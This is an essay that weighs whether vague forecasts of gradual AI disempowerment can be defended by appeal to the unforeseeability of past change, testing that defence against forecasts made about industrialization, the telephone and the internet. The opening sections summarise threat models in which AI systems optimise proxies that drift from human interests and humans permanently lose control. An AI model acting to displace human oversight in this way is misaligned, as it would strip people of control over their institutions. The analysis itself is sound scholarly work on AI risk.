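# Unforeseeable Technological Change as a Defense of Vague AI Forecasts

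## What objection is being answered, and how does the reply go?

A gradual-decline account of artificial intelligence (AI) is a forecast that humans will lose control over their institutions step by step as AI takes over work and decisions. In the more familiar picture, one powerful system seizes control all at once. Critics of gradual-decline accounts raise the vagueness objection, which is that the accounts contain too little about how the decline would happen for anyone to test them or act on them.

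The unforeseeability reply defends forecasters who predict that AI will erode human control but cannot specify how. The argument is that nobody in 1780 could have specified how steam power and factories would transform parliaments and cities, and nobody in 1990 could have specified what the internet would do to newspapers and elections, so these forecasters are in no worse a position than people were just before those changes. How strong the reply is depends on what "specify" means, which is ambiguous.

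### Two accounts of slow decline

The best-known early account comes from Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The first part of his essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual failure that he calls "going out with a whimper". It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as winning a person's vote or lowering the number of reported crimes, from goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out whom to vote for or actually preventing crime. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals far more than that of other goals. In this scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures use such systems to pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, and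 the proxies slowly diverge from those wants. A police force that aims for a low number of complaints ends up suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and patch the proxies, but later the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and machines take it over. People grow richer during much of this, states that slow their adoption of these systems fall behind their rivals, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

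Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its current name six years later, in "Gradual Disempowerment". A version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to function, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. Once AI supplies the labor and the thinking, both reasons weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others. For example, a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labor has little incentive to represent them, and it can use AI to shape the culture in which they might organize against it. Kulveit and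 colleagues expect the loss of influence to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

### The charge of vagueness

Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, raised three early objections to Christiano's story in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) but called none of them decisive.

One was an anecdote about the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving a large class of planning problems. Dantzig had access to early computers through the US military and used one, an IBM 701, to compute an ideal diet. After careful work on the data, he told his wife to serve whatever the program produced, starting that evening. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes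 a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky concluded that people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Somebody in 1950 could have worried that algorithms would make people forget love and justice. That didn't happen, so Christiano needed to give readers a reason to expect something different from machine learning.

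Grue_Slinky also asked where the evidence was, since companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019 and a gradual decline should show early. How capable would the systems have to become before anyone could expect to see it? Finally, Grue_Slinky asked why measurability should be singled out. Deep learning at the time also did badly where data were scarce and where a task called for causal reasoning, and a writer could have based a story of decline on either weakness. This last question seems the strongest, because if any limitation of a technology can be turned into an equally plausible disaster story, the plausibility of one such story is weak evidence for the disaster.

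One commenter answered the Dantzig anecdote by noting that Dantzig could ignore the machine's advice, whereas the systems in Christiano's story act with some autonomy. Another thought the story applied only once AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, a situation with hardly any precedent. That may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the unforeseeability reply, which uses the steam engine as a precedent. A defender who sets Dantzig aside because AI has no precedent would need to explain which features of the steam engine also apply to AI.

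Clarke (2020), a friendlier reader, also found the first part of the essay "quite thin on some important details". *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* points out that Christiano had not made clear why society would be unable to change course, or how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke spent about seventy hours trying to fill the first of these gaps and proposed five mechanisms, including competition that puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage and dependence on systems that society can no longer do without. Describing these mechanisms did not require giving a date or naming a future law or product.

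Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, made the most precise version of the objection in a 2025 comment on "Gradual Disempowerment". Roger thought it probably true that society's alignment with human interests relies on human labor and thought. But the argument seemed to Roger to support a forecast of power concentrated in a few human hands better than one in which every human loses out. Roger could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if they owned the AI-run companies, or what would stop a politician from winning an election by campaigning against a system that starves voters while it builds monuments for machines. Roger asked for a "simple caricature scenario" in which each step feels plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Such a scenario would serve as an existence proof, an example that shows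 something is possible. An essay on a related risk had already persuaded Roger with concrete stories that were openly caricatures.

Such complaints extend beyond gradual accounts. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk more broadly, notes that people have written little about the specific scenarios that lead to catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that those who warn of disaster offer "no standard argument to respond to".

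### How the reply runs

Christiano never hid the lack of detail. The 2019 essay contains the sentence "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Later, in an online question session, somebody asked why people had written so few concrete accounts of how AI leads to catastrophe, and Christiano offered several guesses. One was that "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", so that writers retreat to vaguer stories with a better chance of describing reality. The other guesses were more mundane:

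- It is unclear what anyone would do with such a story once it existed.
- A reader with the right background will find an obvious mistake in any story written in a reasonable amount of time. That is demoralizing, especially if others then treat the mistake as a refutation of the whole view.
- The work is slow and hard.
- Many of the people most interested in the far future expect AI to advance so fast that there is little in between to describe.

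In a follow-up, Christiano said these remarks applied mostly to fleshing out one particular story. He treated thinking about particular questions, such as how well humans will understand the systems they deploy, as a separate exercise. People can work on such questions without guessing any dates.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", made a similar admission when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He called the subject "very fuzzy" and a long way off, and granted that each specific story about it therefore seems somewhat implausible.

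Neither man was defending vagueness by pointing out that nobody foresaw the effects of the steam engine or the internet. Comparisons between AI and industrialization are common, but they usually concern the size of the change. Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk from 2018, granted that AI might have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution and asked what followed for anybody's behavior today. The unforeseeability reply seems to have no canonical statement in print. The version here is a reconstruction, and neither Christiano nor Duvenaud should have to answer for it:

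1. Industrialization and the internet changed economies, states and culture profoundly.
2. Nobody could have specified in advance how they would do so.
3. So a person who forecast profound institutional change on the eve of either one, without specifying how it would come about, would have been right and could not have done better.
4. AI is likely to bring a change of the same kind, no easier to specify in advance.
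5. A missing specification counts against a forecast only if a true forecast of that kind could have supplied one.

**Conclusion:** The lack of specification in a gradual-decline account does not count against it.

Premise 5 is reasonable, since nobody faults a meteorologist in May for failing to name the hour of a thunderstorm in July. But the conclusion is modest and easy to overstate. It removes a reason to disbelieve a vague AI forecast without giving any reason to believe it.

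Nobody's being able to give the particulars of a coming decline is not evidence for or against the decline. Evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one account is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true. By premise 2, nobody can ever give such particulars, so their absence is nearly certain whether or not a decline is on its way, and the ratio is about one. Any support for the forecast has to come from somewhere else. Premise 1 does not provide it, because it concerns change in general, while a gradual-decline account predicts change in one direction.

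Critics can also turn the historical premise against the forecasts it was supposed to protect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified" and finds that they include too few social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions shape a technology's effects, such as mobilizing against it or reacting early to what they expect from it. On Jedlička's reading, "Gradual Disempowerment" has feedback loops that speed the decline and none that slow it. Jedlička adds that real history is full of unexpected turns, which makes extrapolation from present trends a poor guide. This argument is close to premise 2. Jedlička's claim that these accounts are unlikely to unfold exactly as suggested is a weak objection, since Christiano had granted as much in 2019. But pointing out that the future is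 full of surprises does not answer the demand for mechanisms.

### Detail and mechanism

The problem is in premise 2, where "specify how a change will happen" can mean two things. It can mean giving the detail (the dates, actors, products, laws and order of events) or giving the mechanism, a chain of causes by which one change brings about another.

An example from Duvenaud's interview shows the difference between predicting details and giving a mechanism. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly had no part in the enormous new source of wealth that followed. Nobody in 1750 could have predicted the cotton mill, the railway or the names of the families that lost ground. But someone who had never heard of a locomotive could have written that landowners were powerful because land was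 the main source of wealth, so if manufacturing outgrew farming, their share of the nation's income would shrink and their hold on government would loosen. Later generations could have checked that against the record of rents. Duvenaud said the new wealth arose "somehow", which is understandable in speech, but a forecast that gave a mechanism would replace that word with an explanation.

The historical precedent therefore has two possible readings. Under the permissive reading, a forecaster may omit both details and mechanisms, and simply predict that AI will erode human control. Under the limited reading, the forecaster may omit details such as dates and names but must still explain the chain of causes.

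Under this distinction, Roger's request is about mechanism. A caricature's details are made up by design, and Roger wanted to see whether the steps could fit together at all. Replying that nobody could have predicted the railway answers a question about detail that Roger hadn't asked. The reply would address Roger's request only on the permissive reading.

The right reading depends on what people lacked in the historical cases. Suppose they lacked the detail but could often state the mechanism. As invented numbers, suppose somebody stated a sound mechanism in advance for six in ten of the transformations that came, and only one in ten false alarms had a mechanism that looked equally sound. The probability that a forecast lacks a mechanism is then 0.4 if the change is coming and 0.9 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44, so a person who started at even odds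 should drop to about 31 percent when the mechanism is missing. Under these assumptions, a missing mechanism is evidence against a forecast, and the unforeseeability reply does not change that.

Suppose instead that people in the historical cases also lacked mechanisms, and that they lacked them as often before great changes as before false alarms. The ratio is then one again, and the permissive reading holds as far as belief is concerned.

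The defense would still answer only half of the vagueness objection, because the critics also want forecasts they can act on. A government may accept that AI will weaken its citizens' control, but if nobody can describe how that will happen, the government can't tell which law would prevent it.

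## Did people who lived through industrialization foresee how it would change institutions?

The second premise of the unforeseeability reply is that nobody could have specified in advance how industrialization would change economies, states and culture. Britain industrialized first, roughly between the 1760s and the mid-nineteenth century, and many people wrote down what they expected. The leading economists missed the change almost completely, which supports the premise. But other writers, and one of those economists late in life, explained how machines and factories would alter the position of workers and owners, and some of their explanations hold up well.

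### The economists who expected growth to end

Adam Smith (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776), Thomas Malthus (his essay on population, 1798) and David Ricardo (*Principles*, 1817) all wrote while industrialization was under way, and all expected growth to end in a stationary state, in which output stops rising and profits and wages are low. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls the transformation "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". An ordinary Londoner in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution but would have been astonished to hear that Britain was having one too.

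The economists had a good argument. Production needs labor, capital and land, and only labor and capital can grow. Almost everything people made came from the land, including iron, because smelting it burned charcoal made from wood. So a growing country has to farm worse fields or work its existing fields harder, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns.

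Ricardo expected growth to stop as a rising population pushed farming onto worse land. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best fields yield ten sacks of grain per worker, the next best seven and the worst four, and a worker needs four sacks to live. While farmers use only the best fields, each worker leaves six sacks for profit. When population growth forces farmers onto the seven-sack fields, profit there is three sacks per worker. It also falls to three on the best fields, because farmers bid up the rent of good land until it is no more profitable to them than bad land. Once farming reaches the four-sack fields, profit is zero everywhere and nobody has a reason to invest. Wages can't stay high for long either, because better-paid workers raise more children, who then compete for work. Inventions could delay this, but Ricardo thought the final result "will necessarily be rendered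 permanent by the laws of nature".

*The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* says it is disputed how much weight Ricardo put on the stationary state. It also says the classical economists saw that a country could escape this state by importing grain, if landlords stopped defending the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept foreign grain out.

The argument missed that the land limit was really an energy limit, as Wrigley explains in an article for VoxEU. Plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them. Before coal, they supplied nearly all the heat people used, as firewood, and most of the mechanical work, as food for people and draft animals. Making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland. Coal is plant growth stored over geological time, so burning it takes up almost no farmland. At first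 it replaced wood only as a source of heat, but the steam engine then turned heat into motion, which removed the limit on mechanical work too.

Coal was well known long before Smith wrote. By Wrigley's figures, it supplied about 11 percent of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s, and 79 percent in the first decade of the 1800s. So the assumption that production depended on each year's plant growth was already badly out of date in Smith's time. Coal may not explain the whole Industrial Revolution. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's book, argues that England's social and political structure needs explaining as well. But energy is what matters for the economists' mistake, because their argument depended on the supply of land.

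This case is awkward for both readings of the precedent. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had a better mechanism than most forecasters ever have, since it described every earlier economy fairly well, but they were still wrong. Their mechanism could be checked, however, because it implied that the rate of profit would fall and that landlords would keep or increase their share of income. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, while rent fell from around 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 10 percent in 1860. Anyone with those figures could have seen that the theory was failing, and roughly which part of it.

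### Smith and Tocqueville on workers and masters

Smith did much better on a smaller question, how the division of labor would affect workers' minds. The division of labor, which he illustrated with a pin factory, splits a job into simple operations and gives each worker one or a few. In the last book of *The Wealth of Nations*, he argued that people's minds form through their daily work. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of trying. Smith expected such a worker to become unable to judge his country's interests or defend it in war, and he expected this to happen to most working people "unless government takes some pains to prevent it". To prevent it, he proposed cheap parish schools.

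That forecast is conditional and includes a mechanism and a remedy, so a minister could have acted on it in 1776. Governments were slow to do so. Allen finds little increase in schooling or literacy during the Industrial Revolution, and England had no national system of elementary schools until after an act of 1870. Monotonous factory work did spread, but the forecast that it would leave workers too dulled to have opinions about government was less accurate. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) recounts that in August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand wider representation in Parliament, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Many of the angriest workers in those years were weavers who worked at home, so the meeting is an imperfect test of what factories do to the mind, but it is still hard to reconcile with the forecast.

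In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville described the same mechanism in 1840 and added its effect on factory owners. In his example, a worker who has spent twenty years making heads for pins is skilled at nothing else. Larger factories make goods more cheaply but need capital and organization, so rich and educated men enter trades they used to leave to craftsmen. The owner has to understand the whole business, so his mind broadens as the worker's narrows. Eventually the worker depends on the owner and seems born to obey him. "What is this but aristocracy?" Tocqueville asked. He argued that democracy encourages this process, because a population of equals with modest incomes wants cheap manufactured goods.

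Tocqueville then hedged, arguing that rich manufacturers lose their fortunes too often to form a class with shared traditions. In his view, they owe their workers nothing beyond wages and want to use them rather than govern them. He concluded that this aristocracy was among the harshest in history but also among the "most confined and least dangerous". He still thought friends of democracy should watch it, because if a permanent aristocracy ever returned, it would come this way.

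Tocqueville's account of a widening gap between owner and worker fairly describes what happened. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that the factory owners who then gained a political voice spent most of the century in more direct conflict with workers than the landed aristocracy did. Tocqueville's hedges were less accurate, since some employers did want to govern. In the 1880s the Pullman company built a town in Illinois for its workers and was their landlord as well as their employer. Tocqueville's chapter also leaves out trade unions, though they were the most obvious way for workers to become less dependent. His final warning could hardly be wrong, because it would hold even if no lasting aristocracy came back, and would be false only if one came back by a route other than industry, such as land or the army.

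### Ricardo changes his mind about machines

People with no training in economics saw one institutional change coming very early. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that "the Patent Machines are generally in the Hands of the Rich". They were comparing the water frame, which needed a factory and somebody who could pay for one, with the spinning jenny, which poor families owned and could use at home. The spinners saw that costly machines put production under the control of people with capital. People who defend vague AI forecasts by saying technological change is unforeseeable often cite 1780 as a time when nobody knew what was coming.

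Rioters attacked spinning machines in 1779, but the protests died down because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, where displaced spinners found work. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who thought this experience led many economists to expect every new machine to be just as painless. Ricardo was one of the optimists. When John Barton wrote to him in 1817 arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labor, Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor".

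Two years later he retracted it. The third edition of Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* has a new chapter on machinery, built around an example that runs as follows:

1. A capitalist has £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays workers for the year. They produce £15,000 of food and other necessities, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 of profit, a return of 10 percent.
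2. The next year he has half the workers build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. Together with the £7,000 of buildings and tools, that makes £22,000, so he has his capital and his £2,000 profit just as before.
3. He spends the £2,000 on himself. Only £5,500 of necessities remains to pay workers in the third year, where there used to be £13,000.

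The capitalist has lost nothing and now needs to produce only £7,500 a year to keep his profit, but the fund that supports workers has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo explained that he had earlier assumed, mistakenly, that total output rises whenever owners' income does. He concluded that workers who feared machines were not acting from "prejudice and error".

In the chapter, Ricardo also limits his argument. He says that real inventions arrive gradually, so they mostly affect where new savings go. Cheaper goods let capitalists save more, and these savings should "soon" create more demand for labor than the machine destroyed. He adds that a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad. Because Ricardo spelled out each step, other economists could say exactly when the argument applied. By 1830 Senior was teaching, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, that machinery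 could lower general wages in only two cases. One is Ricardo's example, where workers build a machine instead of making goods for workers. The other is a machine that itself consumes more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo had described something similar, a farmer who feeds horses with what used to feed fifty men.

Ricardo may have been responding to changes he could already see rather than foreseeing them, since handloom weavers' wages were collapsing as he wrote. Acemoglu and Johnson report that they fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while cotton factory workers' wages stayed at around 120 pence. Adjusted for prices, the weavers had lost more than half their income. Acemoglu and Johnson think these events changed Ricardo's mind more than Barton's arguments did, and they connect the collapse to the power loom.

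The early fall in handloom weavers' wages doesn't fit the timing of the power loom very well. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and about 240,000 handloom weavers, and in the first decade of the century the machine was hardly faster than a person. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had risen by some 56,000 since 1806, so crowding in the trade probably explains much of the early fall. If so, Ricardo may have partly misread what he was seeing and still correctly predicted what followed. He had described the mechanism before most of the power looms existed. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them, and the weavers never recovered.

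### Marx, Engels and the wage record

The generation after Ricardo could see that output would keep growing, and argued about who would get it. Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845 and, with Karl Marx, *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848. They thought capital would become concentrated because large firms produce more cheaply than small ones, so shopkeepers and craftsmen go out of business and become wage workers. In their account, workers gain nothing from growth because machines keep reducing the need for them, which holds wages down. The *Manifesto* predicts that the worker "sinks deeper and deeper" until the workers, now concentrated in factories and towns, overthrow the owners.

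In 1845 Engels wrote that the next commercial crisis must come by 1847 and that it would push English workers toward socialism. The crisis came in 1847, but the workers did not turn to socialism, and the revolution he thought was close never happened. His record does not fit the assumption that broad outcomes are easier to predict than dates. In an 1892 preface he said he had left his old prophecies in the text, blamed them on "youthful ardour" and thought it remarkable how many had come true.

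The forecast got the direction of concentration right. Allen notes that before 1860 most income from capital came from unincorporated businesses, with the railways as the main exception, and that corporate earnings became steadily more important after that. But the middle ranks did not disappear as soon as predicted. Allen roughly estimates that salaried and self-employed people made up about 16 percent of British workers in both 1801 and 1856.

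The poverty forecast can be compared with a long record of wages. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12 percent. He named this period "Engels' pause". Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. His growth rates show when the change came:

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
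|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

So Engels described something real, but it was ending as he wrote. Allen explains this with a model in which capital is a poor substitute for labor. New technology made workers more productive only if somebody also paid for machines, housing and towns, so capital became scarce and profits rose. Owners saved roughly a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing. Higher profits therefore led to more investment, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with output. Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the turn between those years, which is decent evidence for it.

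In his 1821 chapter, Ricardo argued that profits from machinery would become savings, which would eventually employ more people. He expected this to happen "soon", but he was wrong by decades. Marx and Engels explained what held wages down but not what would later let them rise. Jedlička criticizes "Gradual Disempowerment" for including feedback loops that speed the decline but none that slow it, which would also have been a good criticism of the *Manifesto*.

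Historians still disagree about how bad the pause was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's 46 percent to 39 and points out that Allen's own price index gives a wage gain of 18 percent rather than 12. Crafts also cites two rival series that show larger wage gains. Gregory Clark's shows a gain of about 47 percent over the same sixty years, and the one from Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, shows 35 percent. The second series uses the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a day laborer worked.

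Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. He argues that wages should be adjusted by the prices of everything the country produces, not just what workers buy, when measuring that share. The choice matters because cotton cloth and other exports were getting much cheaper. By his figures, labor's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and the growing share of profits came out of rent. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, also doubt that capital took the gains. They attribute the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth, which fits Malthus's account better than Marx's.

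None of these series shows the typical British worker becoming steadily poorer through the nineteenth century, so they all contradict the forecast of ever-deeper poverty. It is still arguable that the gains went to capital before 1840.

### Popper's charge against later Marxists

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made testability the mark of science, credited Marx with making predictions that could be proved wrong. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he wrote that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out to be false. He criticized Marx's followers for then reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which saved the theory but made it impossible to refute.

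When wages rose, for example, many Marxists said that Marx had meant relative poverty, with workers falling behind owners even as they bought more. This reading has a basis in *Capital* (1867), where Marx wrote that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low". But if the relative version is about labor's share of income, it can be checked too, and the British evidence counts against it. Allen estimates that labor's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. A defender who then says Marx meant alienation or loss of dignity is probably doing what Popper described.

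The sociologist Michael Burawoy answered Popper in "Marxism as Science" (1990). He used the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that revising a theory after a failure is legitimate if the new version makes a new prediction that comes true. Marx had expected socialist revolution to begin in the most industrialized countries. Leon Trotsky revised this in 1906, arguing that Russia's workers could take power first because Russian capitalists were weak and depended on the state and on foreign money. Eleven years later, a party acting in the workers' name took power. This is a serious answer to the claim that Marxists only ever patched their theory after the fact, but it doesn't support the forecast about wages.

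Popper could point to a failed prediction, and Burawoy to a successful revision, only because Marx and Engels had said something definite. Their original theory included reasons why revolution should start in one kind of country and not another.

### An outline from 1879, and a revolution that announced itself

George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), reaches a conclusion much closer to a gradual-decline account. The narrator's friend Trost keeps promising that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator, who has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones, imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves. In this future, people have less and less reason to use their abilities, so they grow feeble and have few children, and natural selection eventually favors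 the machines.

Eliot's story is partly a joke, and it is very thin as a forecast. It names two causes, disuse and natural selection, and gives each about a sentence. It doesn't show employers deciding to buy the machines or a parliament failing to stop them. It is hard to think of any evidence available in 1900 that would have counted against the story. Eliot needed to know almost nothing about machines to write it, so its resemblance to present worries suggests that the idea comes easily to people, and is little evidence that the idea is true.

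*The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, a recent essay by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, gives a reason to doubt the unforeseeability reply, though that is not its purpose. Mounk grants that the French Revolution came with little warning, but puts the Industrial Revolution among the events that "loudly announce their imminent arrival". He thinks that once the first factories stood in the north of England, anyone could see that spinning jennies and steam engines would bring mass disruption.

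Mounk has a point about the cotton towns. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795, and cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent thirty years later. But for the country as a whole, Crafts puts the total growth of output per worker between 1770 and 1820 at about 16 percent, slow enough for a person to live through without noticing. Mounk half concedes this when he writes that the significance of it all "should have been" obvious in Manchester. Even where it was obvious, knowing that something large was happening would not have told anyone whether wages would rise or who would get the vote.

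The cases in this section disprove the claim that nobody could state a mechanism in advance, but we can't infer from them how often people did so. Readers still know Ricardo's and Tocqueville's chapters partly because later events seemed to support them, and the list includes few of the forecasts about machines that failed. The six-in-ten and one-in-ten figures used earlier to illustrate the likelihood ratio are therefore still invented.

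| What happened | How far people foresaw it |
|---|---|
| The commercial crisis of 1847 | In detail: Engels gave the date in 1845, but expected it to lead toward revolution |
| Machines passing into the hands of the rich | Mechanism only: cotton spinners, 1780 |
| Repetitive work narrowing workers' lives and making them dependent | Mechanism only: Smith, 1776; Tocqueville, 1840 |
| Machinery hurting workers while owners gained | Mechanism only: Barton, 1817; Ricardo, 1821 |
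| The growth of large firms | Mechanism only: Marx and Engels, 1848 |
| The long rise in real wages after about 1840 | Mechanism in part: Ricardo, with no idea of the delay; not at all by Marx and Engels |
| Growth continuing without a stationary state | Not at all by Smith, Malthus or Ricardo |

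## Did anyone foresee what the telephone and the internet would do to institutions?

People who argue that technological change is unforeseeable cite the internet as well as the steam engine, but far more records survive of what people expected from the internet. In the early 1990s, newspapers and magazines printed thousands of predictions about computer networks. Researchers later collected them, using a method from an earlier study of the telephone. Many people correctly predicted how others would use the telephone and computer networks, but they were worse at predicting how that use would affect companies, cities and governments. Two groups of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained in advance how computer networks might change institutions. Their explanations were precise enough for others to test, and the results are mixed.

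### Pool's study of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published *Forecasting the Telephone* in 1983. He looked for what people had written about the telephone's future between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, put his total at 186 predictions over 65 years. Pool sorted them into four types, which Book and Frontani later applied to the internet:

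- **Type A:** People will use the invention in manner x.
- **Type B:** People will use it in manner x, and society will change in manner y.
- **Type C:** With wide use of the invention, society will change in manner x.
- **Type D:** Anything else.

Type B comes closest to giving a mechanism because it names a use and a change that goes with it. Type C, like a vague AI forecast, goes straight from the invention to a changed society.

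Pool concluded that some forecasts were "done well and some were done badly". The best came from people who considered the technology and its market together. Bell is the standard example. In 1878, when most customers had a pair of telephones joined by a private wire, he wrote to investors describing a network in which homes and shops would connect to a central office that could link any two of them. He had to consider both what the wires could do and who would pay for them. The people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were mostly journalists and reformers, who had no such reason to check their ideas.

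But forecasters who thought about the market could still be wrong. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a sensible argument about the price of labor, although people now quote it as a blunder, and Britain did adopt the telephone much more slowly than the United States. His mistake was treating the price of labor as permanent. Pool also knew how things had turned out when he looked for what the good forecasters had in common, so his finding is more a hypothesis about forecasting than a test of one.

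According to *1870s – 1940s*, Elon University's short history of the telephone, Pool found people predicting that the telephone would take business from the post office, move people out of cities, make work arrangements more flexible, help criminals and bring about world peace. John Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, wrote in 1891 that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, and it was later developed. But he wrongly expected a world telephone system to require a common language and join everyone "into one brotherhood".

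Forecasters usually seem to predict technology better than its effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise helped little if at all. The better results that people sometimes cite concern technology, not its effects on institutions. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. It judged about 80 percent of those on computers and communication correct, against half or fewer in every other field.

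The prediction about cities shows why effects are harder to predict. The telephone did help people leave, since managers no longer had to live near the plant. It also let companies move their offices away from their factories and into tall buildings downtown. Carty argued in 1908 that a skyscraper without telephones would need so many elevators for messengers that little room would be left for offices. Easier communication over distance spread some activities out and concentrated others, so a forecaster who had the mechanism right could still get the overall direction wrong.

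Pool may have made this mistake himself. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) describes one of Pool's last writings, in which he expected new communications technology to begin changing "unnatural institutions" such as the nation-state, large bureaucracies and megacities. By the United Nations' count, the world had 10 cities of more than ten million people in 1990 and 33 in 2018.

### The internet predictions of the early 1990s

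Book and Frontani, with twelve students at Elon University, gathered 244 predictions about the internet, most of them from 1993 to 1995, when the web was reaching the public. They searched a newspaper database for words such as "predict" and "forecast", and also used *Wired* magazine and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*.

A larger collection followed in 2003, with support from the Pew Internet & American Life Project. According to Elon University, the search started with 200 well-known internet figures, though Pew Research Center says 400, and covered anything they or others had predicted between 1990 and 1995. It produced more than 4,000 statements by about a thousand people, from nearly 500 publications.

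Neither collection grades its predictions. Elon thought it was too soon to do so. Book and Frontani found most of the predictions impossible to measure as worded. They still concluded that the successes "far outweigh what is absent", which can only be an impression.

A few predictions included numbers. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, expected 300 million users by the end of the decade, while Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. The actual number was roughly 400 million. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5 percent of retail purchases to take place online by the end of the decade. In the United States, the share was about 1 percent in 2000 and did not pass 5 percent until around 2012.

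The predictions about institutions are more useful when they include reasons. Esther Dyson, who wrote about the computer industry, reasoned that because anyone can copy digital content easily, much of it would be free, and its makers would use it to attract attention to something they could charge for. She expected much of the money to go to middlemen who filter, recommend and vouch for things. That describes a search engine's business quite well, and Dyson published it years before Google existed.

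James Cappio started from nearly the same fact. He reasoned that if anybody can send an artistic work to anybody else for almost nothing, the need for an entertainment industry "suddenly disappears", but the industry still exists. Both he and Dyson asked what would become cheap, but Dyson also asked what would remain scarce, and her answer was attention and trust. This slightly supports Pool's view that good forecasters consider the market.

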